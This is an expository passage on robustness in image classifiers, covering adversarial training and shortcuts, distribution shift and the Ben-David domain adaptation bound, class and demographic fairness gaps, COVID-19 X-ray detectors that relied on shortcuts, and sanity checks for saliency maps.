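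Whether resistance to attack survives on new photographs is a separate question. Because researchers often overestimate such resistance, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard benchmark that tests each model with a collection of different attacks. The usual score counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly both before and under attack, so the score can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. If a robust network classifies 60% of the old photographs correctly and 48% of the new ones, its score on the new ones is at most 48%, however well it resists attacks.

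### When adversarial changes strengthen a shortcut

Adversarial training might make models perform worse under some shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in 2022 that it can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts, such as the marker in the toy X-ray model. In their analysis, this happened under L1 and L2 limits, and under an L∞ limit when the shortcut had a larger scale than the real feature. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined the conditions more closely and found cases in which the opposite happens.

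Wang and colleagues use a simple model of the problem with a linear classifier. Each input has a core feature, which always agrees with the correct label, and a shortcut, which agrees with it in most of the training data, say 95%. Both features have bell-curve noise. In the test data, the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time, so a classifier that relies on it loses accuracy. Wang and colleagues also replace adversarial training, which alters the data again at every step. They instead train one classifier on clean data, use it to alter the data once, and train another classifier on the result.

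The outcome depends on which feature is easier to learn, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the core feature averages 3 and the shortcut averages 1 in one class, with the signs reversed in the other class and equal noise in both features. An L∞ change of 0.5, deliberately large here, moves each feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class, so the averages become 2.5 and 0.5. The core feature was three times as strong as the shortcut and is now five times as strong, so a classifier trained on the altered data is likely to rely on it more. If the core feature instead averages 1 and the shortcut 3, the same change makes the shortcut relatively stronger.

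Wang and colleagues' calculations follow this pattern. When the data are severely biased and the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, both L2 and L∞ changes can reduce accuracy on the balanced test. L∞ changes can improve accuracy if the bias is moderate, or if it is severe but the core feature is easier to learn. L2 changes gave no consistent improvement. Wang and colleagues found similar results in experiments on artificial data, including those that used ordinary adversarial training instead of their simplified procedure.

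This may help explain why adversarial training does not have the same effect on every natural shift. But we cannot yet use it to predict the effect on a particular collection of photographs because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to measure how easily a network learns each feature of real images. Their analysis also covers only shifts in how often a shortcut matches the label, and nobody has shown that such a shift causes the drop on ImageNetV2.

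### Whether more data solves the problem

Training on much more data gave the most consistent gains in Taori and colleagues' study. Effective robustness reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points there, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. The most accurate network in the study scored 88.3% on the original test. It lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 expected from the trend, so its effective robustness was 1.1.

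More data did not always help. A network trained on 300 million images, about 300 times as many as the standard training set, had an effective robustness of −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness didn't change. Reducing the number of classes didn't change it either. The kind of data therefore seems to matter as well as the amount, although the benefits of size may appear only in collections larger than ImageNet.

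Networks that learn from captions later did much better. CLIP, from OpenAI, and the similar models ALIGN and BASIC train on web images and their accompanying text. They learn to match each image with its own caption rather than those of other images. They can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) counted a classifier as robust if it was right on at least 75% of the ImageNet test and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Among more than two hundred models, only these three met the standard for natural shifts. The largest CLIP model kept 94% of its accuracy, BASIC 97% and ALIGN 98%. The 88.3% network from the earlier study kept 81%.

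A model can keep a larger share of its accuracy than another without having more effective robustness. In the example above, both standard networks have an effective robustness of zero, but the weaker one keeps 78% of its accuracy and the stronger one 84%. Higher original accuracy cannot explain CLIP's advantage, however, because an ordinary network with nearly the same original accuracy (73.3%, compared with CLIP's 75.5%) kept only 42% of it.

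Feuer and colleagues found that all three models that met their standard combined training on captions, at least 400 million images, a large network and long training. They infer that each of the four is necessary, but their comparison cannot establish this because the four features nearly always occur together in the most accurate caption-trained models. Their table suggests that captions, or the variety of the images that come with them, matter even at a small scale. A caption-trained network that used about 12 million images classified only 36% of the ImageNet test images correctly, but kept 72% of that accuracy under natural shifts.

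Another explanation is that the web collections already contain images like those in the new test sets. Taori and colleagues raised this possibility about the Instagram images and ImageNet-R. If a network has seen many sketches and paintings in training, a good score on more of them reflects that broad training and doesn't show that the network can handle unfamiliar data. The network would still be useful for classifying sketches, but there is little reason to expect the same success on a kind of image that is rare on the web. Outsiders could not check the overlap for many of these models because the companies kept the training data private.

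The gains also did not extend to every shift. No model in Feuer and colleagues' comparison met the 90% standard for artificial shifts such as noise and blur. The largest CLIP model kept 68% of its accuracy under these shifts, while the 88.3% network kept 82%. Feuer and colleagues had no such results for ALIGN and BASIC, and they did not test adversarial attacks. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) adds that a model's advantage at one strength of a shift may disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger. This also happened with large pre-trained models, though further training on that shift improved them considerably.

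Even the trend behind effective robustness does not always hold. As the title of *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) indicates, higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. In those cases, a developer who picked the model with the best score on the original test would pick a poor one for the new setting.

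### What a guarantee for new data would need

Larger collections can make good performance on new data more likely, but a guarantee needs assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made these assumptions explicit. Their bound applies to classifiers with two possible answers. Write S for the source, the setting that produced the training data, and T for the target, the new setting. For a model h from a set H of possible models, leaving sampling error aside,

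ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the share of wrong answers in the target. On the right, ε_S(h) is the share of wrong answers in the source, and developers can estimate it with labelled data from the source alone.

The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two models in H disagree in the source compared with how often they disagree in the target. It is twice the largest difference that any pair of models produces. Counting disagreements requires no correct answers, so unlabelled images from the two settings are enough to estimate the distance. In practice, researchers approximate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The distance is greater when the classifier can tell them apart more easily.

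The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve. Calculating it requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small where people broadly agree on the right answers in both settings, as with email users who share a notion of spam. But this is an assumption about the new setting that the source data cannot confirm.

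The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves this lowest total. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree in the target. That rate differs from their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½ d(S, T). In the source, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

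If a model has a source error of 5%, half the distance is 10 points and λ is 3%, its target error is at most 18%. The bound is rarely this informative for large neural networks, because the full version adds a margin for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different labellings the models in H can produce. With a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 unlabelled images from each setting, the margin is about 178, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

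### Two worlds with the same training data

Even a better bound would need assumptions. In the toy X-ray data, ill patients have both the lung shadow and the marker, and healthy patients have neither. Two different worlds could produce exactly this training data. In world A, the shadow is a sign of the disease and the marker means nothing. In world B, the shadow is harmless, but the hospital prints the marker only after a positive blood test, so the marker identifies ill patients.

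Now a new hospital sends images in which half of the patients have only the shadow and half have only the marker. In world A the patients with the shadow are ill, and in world B the patients with the marker are. A model that follows the shadow is right about everyone in world A and wrong about everyone in world B. Any answer about a patient is right in one world and wrong in the other, so a model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. Every training method therefore produces a model with an error rate of at least 50% in at least one of them.

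More data from the old hospital would not help, because those data are the same in both worlds. Unlabelled images from the new hospital would not help either, nor would a certificate, which depends only on the model. Correctly labelled data from a third hospital where the shadow and the marker occur separately would help if the same rule held there. This may partly explain why varied collections do better than larger samples of the same kind, although the photographic experiments do not establish it.

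Ben-David and colleagues' bound remains true in this example, but it gives no useful guarantee. If H contains a model that follows the shadow and another that follows the marker, the two never disagree at the old hospital and always disagree at the new one. Half the distance is then 100 percentage points, so the bound permits any error rate. If a developer shrinks H to just the model that follows the shadow, the distance falls to zero, but λ is then 0% in world A and 100% in world B. Unlike the distance, λ can't be measured from unlabelled images, so the developer still needs labels to find out which value applies.

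One correctly labelled patient from the new hospital would be enough to show which world it is. Real applications need more than one, and Ben-David and colleagues also analyse how to combine a few labelled target examples with many source examples. The developer minimises a weighted average of the source and target errors, with weight α on the target error. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d(S, T) + λ). A larger α reduces the effect of the distance between the settings, but makes the result depend more on the small target sample.

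Some researchers claim that adversarially trained networks make better starting points for new tasks. The usual way to test this is to take a trained network and continue training it on labelled examples of the new task. A robust network might have learned features that are more useful for this purpose, even if it is less accurate on ImageNet. That would not contradict Taori and colleagues' findings, because their networks had to classify the new photographs without further training.

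## Adversarial training and the classes and groups it protects least

Taori and colleagues compared networks by their average accuracy over whole test sets, which cannot show whether adversarial training harms some classes of image more than others. The question matters in practice because *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective defence against adversarial examples, though one that considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

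Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured how this loss is distributed. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 both normally and adversarially, then counted the errors in each class. Their attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. The table shows results for five of the ten classes. Errors under attack include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

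| Class | Error on unaltered images, ordinary training | Error on unaltered images, adversarial training | Error under attack, ordinary training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 100% | 74.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

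On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered images by 23.5 percentage points for cats but only 4.3 for cars. It also reduced the error under attack much less for cats (17 points) than for cars (66 points). CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the difference.

Whether adversarial training made the classes less equal depends partly on whether one measures absolute or relative differences in error. On unaltered images, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but the error rate for cats remained about six times that for cars. Across all ten classes, the relative difference did grow. The four hardest classes had 2.1 times the average error of the other six before adversarial training and 2.8 times afterwards. Under attack, the ordinary network had no class gap because the attack succeeded on every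 image. Adversarial training protected every class better, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, with L2 attacks and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. It also appeared in randomised smoothing, where the certified error was high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships, so some classes get far fewer useful certificates than others.

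### Why the harder class loses more

Adversarial training raised the average error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from about 6% to about 16%, so the gap between classes might have grown only because the network became worse at everything. Xu and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical model of two classes, one more spread out than the other, to find out whether adversarial training can widen a gap without this general decline.

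A version with a single feature shows the mechanism. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve in each class. Class A has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, class B has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The classifier answers "B" for every value above a threshold. The average error is lowest when the threshold is about 0.24, where the two curves cross. Class B is harder because its values are more spread out, so more of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

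If an attacker can shift any value by up to 0.5, the most harmful attack moves every A up and every B down. Adversarial training therefore uses bell curves centred on −0.5 and +0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.24 to 0.25 would then correctly classify another 0.30% of the As but misclassify only another 0.20% of the Bs, because the As are packed more tightly. The average error under attack keeps falling as the threshold rises, until the gain and loss are equal at about 0.68.

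| Threshold | Error on A | Error on B | Average | A under attack | B under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (ordinary training) | 11% | 35% | 23% | 23% | 45% | 34% |
| 0.68 (adversarial training) | 5% | 44% | 24% | 12% | 54% | 33% |

The average error on unaltered data rises by only about one point, but the gap between the classes grows from 24 to 39 points. Class B even becomes more vulnerable to the attack the training was meant to resist. Training minimises the average error, and in this case the easiest way to reduce it is to protect A better and B worse.

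Xu and colleagues proved that this result holds for any number of features of this kind, provided that the classifier is linear and the attack is too weak to bring the two class means together. Under these conditions, adversarial training always lowers accuracy on unaltered data for the harder class and raises it for the easier one.

But in their experiments, every class lost accuracy. To account for this, they added many weak features to the theoretical model, each of which an attacker can reverse. An ordinary classifier uses these features and a robust one does not, so the robust one is less accurate on both classes, with a larger loss on the harder class. This fits the CIFAR-10 results better, but the theorem still covers only linear classifiers on normally distributed data. It also assumes that a class is harder because its data is more spread out, whereas cats may be hard to classify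 mainly because they look like dogs.

### Scoring robustness class by class

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares the robustness of classes without running attacks. For each image, the method takes the network's probability for the correct class, subtracts its highest probability for any wrong class, and multiplies the result by √(π/2), or about 1.25. A misclassified image scores zero. The method then compares the classes by their average scores.

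Shah and colleagues applied the method to 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. Two ImageNet models had a class with a score of 0.000. Shah and colleagues take the consistency across models as a sign that cats are weak because of the images themselves, not the training. But all 17 models had undergone some kind of robust training, so comparing them cannot show how much the training contributed. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that both matter, since cats were already the hardest class for an ordinary network and adversarial training increased their disadvantage.

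Shah and colleagues describe an image's score as a certified lower limit on the L2 change needed to alter the answer. There is reason to doubt this, because the score depends on the network's probabilities, which a setting called the temperature can make more or less extreme without changing the answers. By lowering the temperature to a tenth, they raised the average score of the best ImageNet model from 0.545 to 0.800. At a low enough temperature, nearly every correctly classified image would score 1.25, even if an attacker could still change the answer with a tiny alteration. The score is therefore safer to use as an indicator than as a proof. It works fairly well as an indicator, since after they adjusted the temperature, its ranking of the CIFAR-10 models had a correlation of 0.87 with RobustBench's ranking by accuracy under attack.

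They also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. The gap between the best and worst class supports this, since it was 0.11 in one of the least robust CIFAR-10 models and 0.32 in the one with the highest average score. Their other measure, the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality, gives the opposite result. It measures differences relative to the average, and it was 0.19 for the weaker model and 0.11 for the stronger one. The stronger model's score for cats, 0.335, was also twice the weaker model's score for its best class, so choosing the weaker model for its smaller gap would leave every class less protected.

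### Fairer adversarial training and its cost

The threshold moved against class B because training minimized only the average error, which suggests changing the training objective. Xu and colleagues tried this with a method called Fair Robust Learning. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's errors on images held back from training. If a class does much worse than average, the method gives its errors more weight, trains the network against larger changes to images of that class, or does both. Medical imaging methods that train for the worst-off group of patients have a similar aim.

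When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to deer images that an attack could make the network misclassify, fewer deer images were vulnerable, but the network misclassified more unaltered ones. Training against larger changes to the images reduced the vulnerability without adding those errors.

With both techniques, the error of the worst class on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.7% to 69.5% under attack and from about 34% to 26.8% on unaltered images. The average error under attack also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On the house numbers, the average error on unaltered images fell from 9.4% to 7.7%.

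These results show that adversarial training can produce smaller gaps than those in the first table, but not that the gaps can be eliminated. The method aimed to keep every class's error on unaltered images within five points of the average, but on the CIFAR-10 test set the worst class was still almost ten points above the average.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement from a method that considers both the class an attacked image belongs to and the class the attack makes the model mistake it for. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

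### From object classes to groups of people

A fairness gap is a difference between groups of people, so a network that protects images of cars better than images of cats has a class gap but not a fairness gap. Class gaps can still be dangerous, for example if a car's software recognises one traffic sign much less reliably than the others. Neither kind of gap implies the other. Suppose class B in the threshold example consists of ill patients and class A of healthy ones. At the higher threshold, the model misses 44% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. If the feature follows the same curves in men and women, both sexes have these error rates and the fairness gap is zero. If ill women's values are more scattered or lower than ill men's, the model will usually miss a different share of ill women than of ill men, and raising the threshold may widen the difference.

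Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied whether attackers can target some groups of people more easily than others. They measured how far each photograph lies from the network's decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that would alter the answer. They say a model has "robustness bias" if one group's photographs lie much closer to the boundary than everyone else's. Ordinary fairness measures can miss this. In their illustration, two classifiers label every point correctly. An attacker limited to changes of a fixed size can alter the first classifier's answers for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, and the second classifier's answers for 30% of each.

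One test used standard networks to predict people's age groups from UTKFace, a collection of about 24,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. In every network, predictions tended to be less robust for people labelled "black" and more robust for people labelled "asian" than for the rest, though the differences varied considerably between networks. On another collection, Adience, gender made little difference. Adding a penalty for unequal distances during training reduced the gaps.

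Nanda and colleagues could only estimate how far the photographs lie from the boundary, using attacks for an upper limit and randomised smoothing for a lower one. They compared the estimates with exact distances from a much simpler model for 151 groups, including object classes. Attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, but smoothing matched it in only 101. Guessing would be right about half the time.

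The networks also misclassified the age group in roughly 30% of the UTKFace photographs, and the summary score counts a misclassified photograph as having no protection. Part of the difference between races may therefore come from ordinary accuracy. Nanda and colleagues consider predicting age from faces a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the problem. They trained these networks without adversarial training, so the results show that groups of people can differ in robustness but don't show that adversarial training causes the difference.

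### Adversarial training with a fairness budget

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Rivas and Frank trained models on the Adult dataset, which has 45,222 records of people and their incomes, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They withheld each person's sex from the models but used it to compare the results for men and women. The attacks altered six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

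One version of adversarial training adds a fairness budget, which limits the difference between the average probabilities that the model gives to men and women. The budget is expressed as a squared difference, so a budget of 0.015 allows a difference of √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. Because the limit applies to probabilities, it does not guarantee any particular gap in the final yes-or-no predictions.

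The table shows results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. The positive rate is the share of a group that the model predicts to be high earners, and the true-positive rate is that share among the group's actual high earners. A positive gap means the rate is higher for men.

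| Training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap in positive rate, unaltered data | Gap in positive rate, under attack | Gap in true-positive rate, unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points | 8.0 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points | 8.7 points |
| Adversarial, budget 0.015 | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points | −8.7 points |

Adversarial training largely prevented attacks from widening the gap in positive rates, but it left the existing gap almost unchanged. In a simpler linear model, the gap in true-positive rates on unaltered data rose with adversarial training from 12.2 to 17.3 points, though results varied by four or five points between runs. Rivas and Frank also cite a study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased a measure of unequal error rates on the same dataset.

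The budget roughly halved the gap in positive rates and lowered balanced accuracy under attack by about three points. Most of the improvement came from predicting high earnings for fewer men, whose positive rate fell by 6.4 points while women's rose by 1.8. The budget also reversed the gap in how often the model recognised high earners, from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women, which the overall gap in positive rates does not show.

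Rivas and Frank call this an equal-opportunity reversal, after a definition of fairness that requires equal true-positive rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are high earners, and a model identifies all of them correctly. The true-positive rates are equal, but the model predicts "high earner" for 30% of men and 10% of women. If a rule requires 200 positive predictions in each group, the model must drop 100 high-earning men and add 100 women who are not high earners. This equalizes the positive rates at 20%, but the true-positive rate is then 67% for men and 100% for women.

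The gap in true-positive rates reverses exactly when women's rate gains more on men's than the size of the original gap. In the small network, women's rate rose by 6.2 points and men's fell by 11.2, so women gained 17.4 points on men, more than the original gap of 8.7. Tightening the budget from 0.025 to 0.005 reversed the average gap for both models at every strength of attack, but the gap reversed in only 18 of the 24 individual series of runs. At the tightest budget, the linear model had almost equal positive rates under attack, but its balanced accuracy was 59%, below the ordinary linear model's 64%, so the budget had eliminated the whole benefit of adversarial training.

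These results come from one dataset and three runs, and the attack used in training could change an entry by only 0.1 standard deviations. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same budget to ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is related to robustness. The example with 2,000 people suggests that the reversal can occur without an adversary.

### Fairness as stability between similar people

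Some researchers define fairness in a way that makes it a form of robustness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2012, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that a system is fair if it treats similar people similarly. Let M(x) be the probability that person x receives a favourable decision, and let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purpose of that decision. The system satisfies individual fairness if

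|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. The condition uses probabilities because any fixed pass mark can lead to one applicant being approved and a nearly identical one being rejected.

This is the same kind of mathematical limit that Hu and colleagues place on their networks when they cap how fast the scores can change. If the distance between people is a multiple of the L2 distance between their records, a network with a suitable cap satisfies individual fairness. Researchers can then use tools developed for certification to prove a fairness property.

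Choosing the distance is difficult. People readily agree that a change too small to see in a photograph should not affect the answer, but disputes about fairness are largely about which differences between applicants matter. Suppose a model approves one applicant with a probability of 70% and another, identical except for a two-year career break to look after a child, with a probability of 55%. The model is fair if the break counts as a distance of 0.2 and unfair if it counts as 0.05. Examining the network cannot show which figure is right. Dwork and colleagues assumed that a suitable distance was available for each task and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, subject to public debate.

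Even when the distance between people is agreed, individual fairness does not guarantee equal error rates between groups. Suppose a bank approves applicants with a probability equal to their score on a test from 0 to 1, and the distance between two people is the difference between their scores. Individual fairness holds exactly, because applicants with similar scores have similar chances of approval. Suppose also that applicants who would repay the loan score 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in another, because the test underestimates the second group. The bank then rejects 20% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and 50% in the second, a fairness gap of 30 percentage points.

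This gap would disappear if the distance between any two people who would repay were zero. The condition would then force the bank to approve them all with the same probability, making the false-negative rates equal. But calculating that distance would require already knowing who was going to repay. Equal error rates do not guarantee individual fairness either. A bank could reject every applicant whose application number ends in 1 or 2, which would turn away about 20% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. Two people whose records differ only in that number could then get opposite decisions.

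## COVID-19 X-ray detectors and the explanations used to check them

Error rates alone would not reveal the bank's rule about application numbers, so someone would have to find out what the system bases its answers on. The same problem arose in medicine in 2020, when researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanations to check whether such networks were responding to the disease.

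### Near-perfect scores from two unrelated collections

Papers usually describe how to build a network but don't supply the trained network, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. He and his colleagues therefore built hundreds of variants of a typical detector. They assembled their first dataset in the way that was common at the time, taking 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of images from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital.

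Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This is a real example of the "diagonal" dataset described earlier. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and says that techniques for weakening milder associations do not work when the association is perfect.

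The second dataset looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones taken at several hospitals over a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections but only 0.76 on the Valencia images, so they lost almost half of their advantage over guessing. The AUC of detectors trained on the Valencia images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first dataset.

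Simpler networks had the same problem. Another possible cause was that the images in scientific articles showed unusually clear signs of COVID-19, while the Valencia X-rays were labeled from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

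### How a saliency map is computed

The drop suggested that the detectors used shortcuts but didn't show which ones. To find them, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels said to matter most for an answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

1. Run the network on the image and take its score for one class.
2. For each pixel value, calculate how fast the score would change if that value changed very slightly and all the others stayed the same. Together these rates form the gradient, and the network can compute all of them in a single backward pass.
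3. Ignore whether each rate is positive or negative, and combine the rates for the three colours into one number per pixel.
4. Display the numbers as an image in which brighter pixels have larger rates.

The toy X-ray model computes the score 0.1 × L + 0.9 × M from a lung shadow L and a hospital marker M. Raising L by 0.01 raises the score by 0.001, while raising M by the same amount raises it by 0.009. The gradient is therefore (0.1, 0.9), and the map is nine times as bright at the marker as at the shadow, which is a faithful explanation of this model.

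The gradient can mislead when the score does not follow a straight line. Suppose the marker can be anything from absent (0) to fully dark (1), and the score rises until the marker is half dark and then stays the same. For a fully dark marker the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the marker black even though removing it would lower the score. A method called Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image b, in which the features are absent, and follows a straight path from there to the actual image x. It gives feature i the attribution

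(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for feature i along the path).

In the toy model, with a baseline of (0, 0), a patient with both features gets 0.1 for the shadow and 0.9 for the marker. A patient with only the shadow gets 0.1 and 0. DeGrave and colleagues used a version called Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many baselines. Their baselines were COVID-negative X-rays from the training data.

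### The shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors

Some of the maps marked the lungs. Many also marked the letters that label the patient's left and right sides, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce images that another network can't tell from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the lungs much as the disease would, but it also added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the class they were meant to resemble. This showed that the detectors used something the system had altered, but not how much each alteration contributed.

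DeGrave and colleagues ran a more direct test by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the detector's odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. In the positive image, the odds fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, which is still a confident positive. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four had a larger effect on the negative one.

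The methods worked well together as a safety check. The external test showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested causes that the researchers could confirm by editing images. The external test was not enough on its own, because the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a detector could use it and still score well at the other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining AUC of 0.76 depended on shortcuts present in both datasets.

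DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent. A review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models of this kind, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* later named shortcuts as a major reason.

Explanation maps are better evidence that a detector is flawed than that it is sound. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the maps marked areas that radiologists also considered important, but their experiments still showed that the data were biased.

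### Maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the network learned, so the methods that produce these maps need testing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until none of the learned weights remained. Ordinary gradient maps changed considerably, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines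 the objects in a picture without using a network.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer soon bore no relation to the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. A black background compared with a black baseline therefore gets zero whatever the network has learned, so even random gradients leave the object's shape visible.

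In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

The tests have a weakness when a picture contains only one object, because maps of a trained and an untrained network may both mark it for lack of anything else to mark. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation then both marked the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. How the maps are compared also matters. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that in the 2018 experiments some numerical measures distinguished the trained network from the random one when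 their maps looked very similar.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were random. A faithful explanation method must pass this test, but a method can pass and still be wrong. For example, a method could report the toy model's weights in the wrong order, giving 0.9 to the shadow and 0.1 to the marker. It would pass because its output changes whenever the weights change, but its explanation would be false.

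### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on shortcuts they had planted. In one experiment, networks estimated age groups from X-rays of hands, and every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers tested whether a network relied on its shortcut by adding the shortcut to images from other classes. They counted the network as reliant if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the class linked to the shortcut, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

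For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal map marks only the tag. The table shows how closely the actual maps resembled this ideal. A score of 1 means identical, and scores above 0.75 mean a strong visual resemblance. All the images contained the tag.

| Task | Gradient map, network relying on tag | Gradient map, sound network | Guided Backpropagation, network relying on tag | Guided Backpropagation, sound network |
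|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it, and for dog breeds the sound network's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal. A bright mark on a letter is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a network uses it, which is why the swapping experiment on the COVID-19 detectors was so important. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

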